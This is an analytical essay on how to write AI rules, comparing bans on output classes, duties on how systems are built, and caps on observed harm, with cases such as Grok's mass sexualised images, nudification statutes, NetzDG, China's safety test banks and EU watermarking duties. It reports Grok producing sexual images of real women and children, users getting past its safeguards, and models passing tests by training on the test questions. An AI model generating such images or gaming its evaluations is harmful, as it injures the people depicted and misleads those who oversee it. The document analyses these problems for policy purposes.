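# Regulating AI by output category, by system property, or by observed outcome

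## The three kinds of rule

A government that wants to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can write three kinds of rule. It can forbid certain outputs, such as sexual images of a real person made without consent. It can prescribe how firms build and run their systems, regardless of what those systems produce. Or it can limit the harm that people actually suffer and let firms decide how to stay within that limit. Statutes often mix these approaches, sometimes within a single clause, so it helps to separate them first using one example.

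The example is an image service that can undress people in photographs. A user uploads a photograph of a colleague with a request and gets back a realistic image of her in a bikini or naked. Such tools had existed on niche websites for years, but they reached a mass public at the end of December 2025 through Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users sent photographs of women and children to Grok's public account on the social network X and asked it to strip or pose them, and it posted the results in public. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

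A **content rule** forbids a described class of output. For this service, it might read: "Nobody may generate a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's explicit consent." *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes similar wording from the EU's ban on systems that generate such images, which has been in force since 2 December 2026. The sample rule would not cover the many Grok pictures that showed women in bikinis.

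A **system rule** concerns how a firm builds or runs a system: "An image service must pass every finished picture through a nudity detector and withhold whatever the detector flags." A firm without a detector breaks this rule even if no user ever asks for a nude. A firm with a detector obeys it even if the detector misses half of them. Because the sample demands a technical property, it is a *feature requirement*. The other form of system rule is a *process duty*, which demands an activity: "Before offering photo editing, a provider must assess how users could turn it against the people in the pictures, test for that, and keep the results for five years." (In EU law the provider is the firm that places the system on the market.)

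An **outcome rule** limits harm, or a measured stand-in for harm, observed in real use: "In any quarter, no more than one in 100,000 image views on a platform may be a view of a forbidden image." The firm may meet the limit by using a detector, employing human reviewers, or removing photo editing. The rule still needs a content definition, because somebody has to define "forbidden image".

### From development to injury

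The harm comes about through a chain of development, system, output, exposure and injury. A firm trains and tests a model, then offers it through a service with certain filters and certain users. The service produces a picture, other people see it, and the woman in it suffers. Process duties apply mostly to development, and continue for as long as the firm runs the system. Feature requirements apply to the system, content rules to the output, and outcome rules to exposure or injury. An outcome rule on injury often takes the form of liability, where the firm pays for each person it has harmed.

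On X, generating an image was nearly the same as exposing people to it, because the Grok bot published whatever it drew. X restricted its Grok account in January 2026, but Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. That restriction would have counted as a success under a cap on views on X, even though a content rule would still have applied to every picture users made in the app.

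Choosing where a rule applies in the chain from development to injury involves a trade-off. Legislators care about injuries, but these can be counted only after they happen. A duty that applies during development takes effect earlier, but it relies on a guess that the required work will prevent some injuries.

### The older vocabulary

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) used a similar scheme, dividing a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and matching a type of regulation to each.

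*Management-based* regulation applies at the planning stage. For example, 1996 US rules require meat and poultry processors to identify the points in their production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each, and record whether they kept to it. *Technology-based* regulation, which many writers call prescriptive, applies when firms act and specifies the equipment they must use or the steps they must follow. *Performance-based* regulation specifies a social outcome that firms must achieve or avoid, or a proxy for that outcome.

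Their word "output" can mislead readers from AI because it includes pollution, accidents and other effects on society. It covers both a generated picture and any injury the picture causes, so content rules, which set the permitted amount at zero, and outcome rules both count as performance-based. Grouping them may not matter much for a chemical plant, but for an image service it puts a picture that nobody opened in the same category as serious harm to a person's life.

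The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written for high-hazard industries, sorts rules by whether they command means or ends, and by whether they target a single contributor to the problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). A requirement to install a particular type of valve is micro-means, and a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions is micro-ends. A duty to carry out risk analysis is macro-means, and a duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards is macro-ends. The framework also warns that some professionals use "performance-based" for limits on measured results, while others use it for duties to run a management programme, which set no limit on results.

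| Kind of rule | Where it applies | Usual older label |
|---|---|---|
| Process duty | Development, and running the system | Management-based |
| Feature requirement | System | Prescriptive or technology-based |
| Content rule | Output | Performance-based, with a limit of zero |
| Outcome rule | Exposure or injury | Performance-based; liability, if the rule concerns injury itself |

The fit is not always exact. A duty to inspect equipment every six months requires an activity but leaves the firm nothing to plan, so the National Academies would group it with the valve rule.

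Separately from these three kinds, rules differ in how specific they are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. For AI, it contrasts a requirement to evaluate advanced systems for dangerous capabilities before release with a principle that such systems should be safe and secure. Specific rules give firms certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles last longer but cost more to enforce. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and notes that writers have also called the broad end performance-based, outcome-based, goal-based and management-based, without agreeing on whether these terms are synonyms.

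Each of the three kinds of rule can be precise or vague. A content rule can forbid images of "intimate parts" or "degrading" images, and an outcome rule can cap views at one in 100,000 or tell the firm to avoid serious harm. A drafter who has chosen to write "principles" must therefore still decide whether they will govern content, system properties or outcomes. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Cary Coglianese applied the older vocabulary to AI and favoured management-based rules because the uses of machine learning vary so widely.

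### Facebook's white paper of 2020

The same choice arose some years earlier in social media regulation. In *Charting a Way Forward*, a white paper on regulation outside the United States, Bickert (2020), then Facebook's vice president for content policy, described three options for governments. They could require systems and procedures, such as channels for reporting posts and regular publication of enforcement figures. They could set performance targets, such as a threshold for how often users see posts that break the platform's rules. A company that exceeded the threshold could face closer oversight, improvement plans or eventually fines. Or governments could define forbidden content themselves, beyond what was already illegal. These options correspond roughly to system rules, outcome rules and content rules.

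Facebook preferred required procedures, which Bickert thought would push companies to balance safety against free expression and privacy. She wanted these rules to govern companies' processes rather than dictate product features, because orders like "put this button here", she wrote, had sometimes made users less likely to report dangerous posts quickly. She thought legal definitions of forbidden content were hard to apply at scale, since moderators often have only the text of a post and a few hours to decide. She also thought targets would tempt companies to define hate speech more narrowly, make reporting harder, or stop looking for violations that nobody had reported.

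Her best evidence came from Facebook's records. The company measured the average time that terrorist propaganda stayed up before removal. Its engineers then built a tool that found old propaganda, some of it years old, that no user or government had reported. Removing it made the site cleaner but the average much worse. For example, if a company removes 1,000 posts after one day each, the average is one day. If a new tool also finds 100 posts that are two years old, the average jumps to about 67 days. A law that capped this average would have punished Facebook for building the tool.

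Douek (2020), in *Facebook's White Paper on the Future of Online Content Regulation*, called Facebook's paper thoughtful but pointed out that the company had an obvious interest in the answer. Required procedures would have left Facebook to write its own content standards. Douek added that the incentives Bickert described already affected Facebook's voluntary figures, because rising removal counts looked like progress and no outsider verified them. Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, dismissed Facebook's paper as "not enough". According to VentureBeat (2020), he complained that it left out Facebook's market dominance and failed to spell out the company's responsibilities.

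This affects the ranking but not the arithmetic of the propaganda example. Bickert conceded that companies could also game procedures, for instance by hiding the appeal button if the law made them publish the number of appeals. She thought companies would be more tempted to game targets, because a bad number would bring fines. But a legislature can attach fines to a procedure just as easily, so that part of her argument is more about penalties than about the kind of rule.

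The parallel with AI is also limited. Bickert insisted that platforms are intermediaries for what their users post, but the provider of an AI image service makes the picture with its own model. The provider also controls the development and system links of the chain, where there is much less to regulate at a platform that only hosts pictures.

### Outputs, views and injuries

The *violation rate* and *prevalence* are easy to mistake for measures of harm. The violation rate is the share of outputs, on test prompts or in real use, that fall into a forbidden class. Prevalence is the estimated share of content views on a platform that go to forbidden content.

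A violation rate depends heavily on how one defines the class. Conger and colleagues got their figure of 41 per cent by running two AI models over 525,000 Grok images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checking a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit whose figures they also report, got 65 per cent from a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent of its own collection of more than 20,000 images.

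All of these classify a picture by what it shows. A picture does not show whether the person in it consented, so none of them gives the violation rate for the sample content rule above. A single rate also hides differences in severity. The Center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, 0.5 per cent of the total, which would barely change a rate that also counts adults in swimwear.

Suppose a law admits an image service to the market only if it produces a forbidden image for at most one in a thousand standard test prompts. This rule tests a property of the system, using a definition of forbidden content. Despite its numerical limit, it is not an outcome rule, because the test measures outputs in a laboratory before the public has seen any. The National Academies give a similar example, a requirement that an electrical component pass a test for shock resistance, which concerns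 the component and not the number of people who get shocks.

A system can score well on a test and still cause a great deal of harm. Users may ask for things its designers did not think of. A test made up of requests for full nudity, for example, would have missed the bikini images. The score is also a rate, so it doesn't reflect how many images the system makes. If one image in a thousand were forbidden, Grok would have made about 310 forbidden images among the 311,762 it produced before the surge and about 4,400 among the 4.4 million it produced during the surge, even though the system and its score were the same.

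Prevalence is a proper stand-in for harm, since it comes from real use, and a cap on it is an outcome rule. It can differ enormously from the violation rate. Let V be the violation rate of a service that supplies all the images on a platform, and let k be the number of views an average forbidden image draws for each view of an average permitted one. Then

prevalence = Vk / (Vk + 1 − V).

If V is 1 per cent, prevalence is about 17 per cent when forbidden images are 20 times as popular as the rest, and about 0.1 per cent when they are a tenth as popular. Bickert defended prevalence for this reason, arguing that a regulator should care more about one hateful post that millions see than about twenty that only their writers see.

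Still, prevalence measures exposure rather than injury. A fake nude seen by six people in the victim's office barely raises it. Prevalence also falls when users view more of other content. X's head of product announced record engagement during the Grok surge, and those extra views would have enlarged the denominator without reducing the number of women harmed. Bickert herself listed content that does harm even with no audience, such as the live streaming of child sexual exploitation, and she proposed measuring how fast the platform acts in such cases.

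### Three questions for every rule

The three kinds of rule differ in how easily a regulator can check compliance. For a rule about system properties, an inspector can establish whether a service has a nudity detector. A rule about output categories may depend on whether the woman in a picture consented, which is harder to establish. Rules about outcomes are also hard to check because regulators never learn of many injuries.

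*Can a firm game the rule* by satisfying its wording or its measure without achieving its purpose? X, for example, introduced a company rule barring requests for images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

A rule can become outdated as AI changes. A ban written for altered photographs does not cover cloned voices, and a requirement to install a particular detector is useful only to the extent that the detector still catches what it is meant to.

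## Writing a ban on a class of content

The sample content rule against fake nudes was one sentence long. An engineer building a filter from it, or a judge applying it, will also need to know which body parts count as intimate, whether a surgeon may make such a picture, whether the user or the service is liable for a breach, and whether the service must stop the picture from appearing or only take it down after someone complains.

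Two recent American statutes regulate nearly the same images very differently. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a federal law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including fake ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* forbids services from producing fake nudes. It took effect on 1 August 2026, and a federal appeals court suspended it two months later.

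### Describing the class

Both statutes define the class by what a viewer would believe. The federal law covers a "digital forgery", which it defines as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Minnesota's law covers an image that shows an intimate part that was not in the original photograph, if it is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person shown. Neither definition covers cartoons. A photorealistic nude stamped "made with AI" may also fall outside them, since few people would mistake it for an authentic photograph, though the woman in it may be no less humiliated. A drafter who wants to cover labeled images should state that a label does not exempt them.

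A definition borrowed from another law may fit a content ban poorly, as Minnesota's "intimate part" shows. The legislature took the term from the state's sexual assault law, where it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That list suits a law about unwanted touching, but in a law about pictures it could cover a service that swaps a man's jeans for running shorts. The state already had a narrower definition in its law on sharing private sexual images, which lists the genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipple. The wider list may well cover Grok's bikini pictures, most of which the narrower one would have missed.

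One way to test a definition is to ask which of its terms someone could apply by looking only at the picture. They could judge nudity and, mostly, realism. They often couldn't judge identity, because a birthmark can identify a person under the federal definition, and under Minnesota's it is enough that the person depicted recognises herself. They could never judge consent. A drafter can't simply remove the terms that require outside information, because they are often the ones that make the ban fair. But a filter can apply only the terms that can be judged from the picture, so it will tend to block more than the law forbids.

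### Exceptions and consent

Congress defined consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" given without force, fraud or coercion. It added two clarifications that most bans of this type need: agreeing to the creation of an image is not consent to its publication, and neither is sending the image to another person.

If a forgery depicts an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that its publication caused harm or was meant to. If it depicts a minor, they must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually, regardless of consent. The law exempts police work, court filings, medicine, science, education, reports of unlawful content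 and people who publish nude images of themselves.

Minnesota's ban has no consent exception. On its face, it covers an adult who asks for a fake nude of herself, a film studio with an actor's signed contract, and a surgeon who shows a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction. The only exemption is for tools that require the user's "technical skill", which the statute defines as substantial artistic or technological skill and judgment in controlling the output. The ban therefore exempts a conventional photo editor used by a trained retoucher but covers a one-click app that makes the same image. The same editor could fall under the ban if its maker lets users edit images by typing a prompt.

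One argument for leaving out a consent exception is that a service cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented. If the exception requires no proof, services may just add a tick box reading "I have permission", which a stalker will tick as readily as anyone else. A ban could instead keep the exception but make the service prove consent, for example by requiring a live check that the user is the person in the photograph. An adult could then make a picture of herself, but she would have to hand over identity data.

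### Naming who is liable

A single fake nude may involve a user who asked for it, a firm that trained the model, another firm that built an app on the model, and a platform that hosted the picture. If a ban doesn't specify which of them it applies to, each can blame the others.

Under the federal law, anyone who knowingly publishes the image faces up to two years in prison, or three if it shows a minor. Someone who generates a fake nude and keeps it on a laptop commits no offence under this law. Minnesota's law makes anyone who owns or controls a service liable if they allow a user to nudify an image with it, and does not require the owner to have known. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages. The statute also forbids advertising such services,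 and it sets no penalty for the user.

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes a wider shift among states from punishing people who make or share deepfakes to targeting the tools, as Texas and California have also done. The EU ban on nudification systems also targets the system. xAI, by contrast, has begun suing users who, it alleges, got around Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

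Targeting the tool has a practical advantage, since a few dozen services are easier to find than millions of anonymous users. But "owns or controls" doesn't make clear who in an AI supply chain is responsible. If a small app sends its users' photographs to another company's model, both companies arguably control the service. A website that hosts freely downloadable models may "allow a user to download" one that can undress people in photographs, even if the model was built for landscapes. EU law already names two of the possible responsible parties, the provider and the deployer (the person or firm that uses a system under its own authority). Drafters elsewhere can borrow this distinction and assign a duty to each.

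### Removing content on a deadline

A ban can require a service to prevent forbidden content or to remove it after someone reports it. Most of the experience is with removal. The best-known early test was Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which applied in full from January 2018 to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. It relied on a list of existing crimes, such as incitement to hatred, and created no new class of forbidden speech. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful content and generally seven days to remove other unlawful content. Networks faced fines of up to €50 million for a deficient complaints system, but no fine for removing a lawful post. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the NetzDG.

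Critics predicted *over-removal*, meaning that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. According to the platforms' reports for the first half of 2018, Facebook removed about 21 per cent of the items that users reported under the law, YouTube about 27 per cent and Twitter about 11 per cent. Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany's NetzDG*, concluded from these figures that the law had not driven platforms to delete reported posts without checking them first.

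Facebook's removal rate of 21 per cent shows that it rejected most complaints, but not how many of the posts it removed were lawful. To find out, lawyers would have to read a sample of the removed posts, and the law did not require networks to publish one. For this reason, Tworek and Leerssen (2019), in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*, judged that the reports contained too little information to settle the question. Facebook also checked reported posts against its own community standards first, and it put its NetzDG complaint form where few users found it, so its report covered only 1,704 items. The German authorities fined it €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints. Liesching and colleagues (2021) later interpreted their finding that platforms removed most content under house rules as a sign of over-removal. That is plausible, but a platform may enforce its house rules for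 commercial reasons unrelated to the law.

The Take It Down Act requires a platform to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request needs a signature, enough information to locate the image, contact details, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. Congress included exceptions for public concern, medicine and education in the criminal offence but did not repeat them in the removal duty.

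The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began to enforce this duty on 19 May 2026. It also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore a valid request or offer no way to make one (FTC, 2026). Shortly before enforcement began, it had reminded fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), for victims whose images were still online after the 48-hour deadline. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, reports the first seizures of internet domains under it.

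A platform's incentives under the Act all point towards removal. Keeping an image it should have removed can cost it up to $53,088 per violation. It faces no liability for removing an image in good faith when the facts make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later turns out to be lawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to err on the side of removal after a valid notice unless the content is clearly lawful. This advice is good evidence about incentives, but nobody can yet infer from it how many lawful images platforms have removed. A legislature may accept the imbalance for images of this kind, because wrongly deleting a nude usually harms the public less than wrongly deleting a political post. A simple correction would be to give the poster notice and a right to contest the removal.

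### Why the deadline does not fit a generator

A removal deadline starts only when someone who has seen the picture complains. When a user makes a nude image from a colleague's photograph in a private app, the colleague doesn't know about it and the user won't complain, so the 48-hour period never begins. If she finds out, the service can delete its copy but not the one on the user's phone. A duty to remove identical copies also doesn't cover new pictures, which the model can generate from the same photograph in seconds with slightly different pixels.

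The speed of image generation makes the problem worse. At the pace of the Grok surge, a service produces nearly a million images in 48 hours. A platform can use those 48 hours to have a person review a disputed post, but a generator has to screen each image before delivering it, while the user waits.

The FTC faced this mismatch almost immediately, when it sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer nudification tools on 20 May 2026. It had to treat each company as a "covered platform" (FTC letter, 2026), a category for services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content or regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate images. According to the FTC's announcement of the letters (2026), the apparent violation was that the companies gave victims no process for requesting removal. A company could fix that violation by adding a request form and answering requests within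 two days, while still offering its nudification tool.

A ban on generated content therefore needs a duty to prevent it. Deadlines are still useful, but they should apply to the fault that let an image through rather than to the image itself. A drafter might write: "A provider that receives a credible report that its service produces forbidden images must block the method described within 72 hours." The victim, a journalist or a rival firm could make the report, and a fix would protect people who never knew anyone had targeted them.

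### What prevention does to permitted pictures

No filter stops every forbidden picture without stopping some permitted ones, and when forbidden pictures are rare the second error can dwarf the first. Suppose a service generates 10 million pictures, of which one in 10,000 is forbidden. That makes 1,000 forbidden pictures and 9,999,000 permitted ones. A detector catches 95 per cent of the forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

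correct flags = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

wrong flags = 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990

share of flags that are correct = 950 / 100,940 ≈ 0.9 per cent

A service that withholds everything its detector flags thus blocks about 105 permitted pictures for every forbidden one. The detector may still be quite good. On a service where one picture in ten is forbidden, 91 per cent of its flags would be correct. A vendor who tests it on equal numbers of forbidden and permitted pictures can truthfully advertise that 99 per cent of its flags are correct. A drafter given such a figure should ask what share of the test pictures were forbidden.

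Human review offers limited help. At ten seconds per picture, checking the 100,940 flags would take about 280 hours, and the reviewers still could not tell whether anyone had consented. The detector has also missed 50 forbidden pictures. At Minnesota's maximum penalty, those could cost the service $25 million, while the 99,990 wrongly blocked pictures would bring no penalty, though they would annoy some customers. A cautious firm will therefore make its detector more sensitive and block still more pictures. The result is *over-refusal*, in which the system declines requests or withholds outputs that the law permits. It is the equivalent, for generators, of over-removal.

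### China's pass marks

China's authorities set limits on both kinds of error. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but firms have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the filing procedure for services that can shape public opinion. Georgetown University's CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures.

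The standard defines the forbidden class by listing 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern violations of other people's rights, such as using someone's likeness without permission. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter for services in sensitive fields such as medicine. Some of these risks are ordinary legal categories, but others are open-ended. One covers content "harming the national image", and four are catch-alls for "other" content of the same type.

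Providers test their models against the list with a bank of questions written to provoke risky answers. The bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the others. Providers must update it at least monthly. A second bank contains questions the model should refuse, and a third contains questions it should answer.

| What the test measures | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
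|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of permitted questions | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Only the 90 per cent floor appears in the body of the standard. The bank sizes, samples and refusal limits are in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), used the same percentages but placed them all among its main requirements. It also let providers do the assessment themselves if the responsible managers signed the report.

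#### What the limit on refusals guards against

A model that refused every question would pass the other two tests with a perfect score, because a refusal contains no incitement and leaks no trade secrets. It would fail the test on permitted questions, which allows no more than 15 refusals out of 300. The bank of permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. These subjects are close to the forbidden ones, so a provider that blocks every prompt containing a sensitive keyword should fail.

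However, the test counts refusals, so a model can pass by giving a bland or slanted answer, such as an approved account of a historical event. The bank also doesn't have to include permitted questions on other subjects where models tend to be overcautious, such as computer security or crime fiction. For an image service, a drafter could adapt the idea by filling the permitted bank with requests for acceptable images that resemble banned ones, such as swimwear catalogues, classical sculpture and diagrams for breast self-examination.

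#### How much a pass proves

Chance has a large say near the pass mark. If each of 1,000 answers is independently acceptable with probability p, the system passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) p^k (1 − p)^(1000 − k), summed over k from 900 to 1,000.

A system with a true rate of 88 per cent passes about 3 per cent of the time. One at 89 per cent, a point below the floor, passes about 17 per cent of the time, and one at 91 per cent, a point above it, passes about 88 per cent of the time. If the provider of the 89 per cent system can draw a fresh sample after each failure, it has a better than even chance of passing within four attempts. Requiring a pass on both the human-judged and the software-judged sample makes the test stricter. If the samples are independent and the judges make no errors, the 89 per cent system passes both about 3 per cent of the time, but the 91 per cent system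 passes both only 77 per cent of the time.

These figures are calculated as if the questions were drawn from an unlimited supply. If the bank holds exactly 2,000 questions, the sample is half of it. The sample then measures the model's performance on the bank quite precisely, but it measures performance on anything else only as well as the bank represents it.

Averaging across 31 risks hides more than sampling does. Twenty questions on the unauthorised use of a person's likeness are 1 per cent of a 2,000-question bank. A model that failed all twenty, and all fifty on violence, obscenity and pornography, would lose 3.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. An image service that produced fake nudes of anyone on request might therefore meet the minimum score. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would prevent this, but the provider would need far more than twenty questions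 per risk to measure performance on each one.

The floor also applies to the model's output before any further processing, including filtering by the service. That partly explains how a standard for public services can tolerate failure on one provocative question in ten.

#### Training on the test

The standard permits providers to train on test questions, and in one place suggests it. The training measures it lists as optional include building a "safety risk test question bank" of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to optimise the model, and then testing again. No clause requires this bank to differ from the "generated content test question bank" used for the 90 per cent test, or requires providers to hold back any questions from training.

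Training a model on its known failures is sensible engineering, but using the same questions to score it is a problem, because a model can learn 2,000 questions without learning to handle a new one. Monthly updates help only if the new questions are really new to the model. The simplest fix is a clause such as "The assessor must draw the test questions from a set that the provider has not seen and has not used in training." Someone other than the provider would then have to write the questions and pay for them.

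### The free-expression objection

A ban on content gives the state power over what people may say or depict. Open-ended items like those in the Chinese list make that power broad. A legislature can use a ban on "harming the national image", for example, to forbid most criticism of itself. Courts in the United States presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is unconstitutional unless it passes "strict scrutiny", which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

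Narrow bans can pass that test. In *State v Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's earlier law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The court accepted that the law covered some protected speech, but upheld it because the legislature had drafted it narrowly. The law defined the images precisely, applied only to people who shared them intentionally and without consent, listed seven exemptions, and did not restrict speech on public matters. The court said people could meet the consent requirement if they "simply ask permission."

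Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compared the new nudification ban with that judgment and found that it lacked most of the saving features. Masnick, who has no sympathy for xAI or for nudification apps, called the ban badly drafted and far too broad. Minnesota has defended it as a response to child sexual abuse material generated by products like Grok, but the text is not limited to images of minors. Masnick thought a ban on AI-generated abuse images of children might have survived.

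xAI's lawsuit has not yet produced a ruling on that argument. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because the company had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues, as MPR News reported.

So narrow drafting answers much of the objection, and Minnesota could adopt most of it by adding consent, intent and a list of exemptions. But a filter cannot apply exemptions, so a service that faces heavy penalties may block the surgeon and the artist even if the statute exempts them. *Casillas* also concerned people who deliberately spread private pictures, whereas a ban on generation applies before anyone has shared the picture, and to a firm that may not know it exists. A legislature could limit liability to firms that knew, or had received notice, that their service was producing such images.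 That would protect general-purpose tools, but it would also give their makers a reason not to check for such images.

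## Writing a duty about how a system is built and run

A system rule covers the system that produced a picture and how that system was built, so its drafter does not have to settle whether the woman in the picture consented. But somebody must still decide how well a required feature has to work, or how much risk may remain after a firm's assessments, and recent AI laws mostly leave that decision to the firm.

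### Marking generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is a feature requirement. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market. A provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

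The article's first sentence requires a mark, and its second requires the technical solution to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. On a plain reading, the feasibility qualifier limits only how good the mark must be. A provider must therefore mark text even if it is hard to mark, but it can argue that a fragile mark is the best anyone can do.

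The article exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The exemption therefore covers an app that brightens a photograph, but not one that edits it to make the person in it appear nude.

Providers have two main ways to mark a picture. They can attach metadata, such as a digitally signed record of which system made the file. Metadata is easy to read and hard to forge, but a screenshot does not keep it. They can also add a watermark by slightly altering the pixels in a pattern that only a detector can see. The watermark usually survives a screenshot, though heavy editing weakens it.

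Text is harder to mark, which is one reason to allow for the type of content. In one common method, a secret key picks half of the model's vocabulary to favour before each word, and the model chooses from that half more often than it otherwise would. Ordinary text takes about 50 per cent of its words from the favoured halves. If marked text takes 60 per cent, a marked message of 25 words has 15 favoured words, and about one in five unmarked messages of that length would have at least as many by chance. A marked passage of 400 words has 240, which fewer than one in 20,000 unmarked passages would reach. The provider cannot make the mark in the short message as reliable as the mark in the long one unless the model distorts its choice of words much more.

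The European Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice to specify what the article's adjectives require. The drafts of December 2025 and March 2026 called for signed metadata together with an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique is enough. They also called for a free tool that the public could use to check a file. A provider that does not sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the article.

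The article sets no minimum detection rate. A drafter could set one by writing: "After compression, a screenshot, or cropping by a quarter, the provider's detector must still recognise at least 95 per cent of marked images, and it may flag at most one unmarked image in 10,000." An inspector could test that quickly. But a provider could tune its watermark to survive only those three edits, and within a few years the figures might look too lax or impossible to meet. What counts as "technically feasible" changes as technology improves, though a regulator has to argue over what is feasible each time it wants to enforce the duty.

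Marks help against deception but do little for the victim of a fake nude. They work only if a platform or browser detects them and alerts the viewer. People who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers can often remove the marking step.

### Three process duties compared

The EU's AI Act imposes process duties on "high-risk" systems, which are those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which other firms can build into many products. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of the most powerful models.

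| Rule | What the firm must do | What it must write down | Level of safety it must reach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Find, reduce and test for risks; check training data; allow for human oversight | Technical documentation, kept for ten years; automatic logs; instructions for deployers | Remaining risk must be "acceptable" and accuracy "appropriate" | Adopted in 2024, but the EU has postponed the duties, for most uses until December 2027 |
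| General-purpose code, safety chapter | Assess models for severe risks; apply safeguards; report serious incidents | A safety framework, and a report on each model for the Commission's AI Office | The limits that the firm sets in its own framework | Voluntary; the statutory duties behind it have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Follow its own safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state | A public framework, reviewed every year; a public report on each new model | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |

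A tool that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk under the Act. Its provider must list the foreseeable risks, such as the tool rejecting qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The provider must reduce these risks by design where it can, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand. If one provider limits the gap in rejection rates to 3 percentage points and measures 2, while a competitor sets a limit of 10 and measures 8, both pass their own tests. The Act requires thresholds appropriate to the tool's purpose, so an authority could challenge the 10-point limit, but it couldn't point to a figure in the statute. The Act also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges, which leaves the decision to the provider, at least at first.

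European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in this detail. A firm that follows an officially recognised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards may therefore matter more to an engineer than the Act does.

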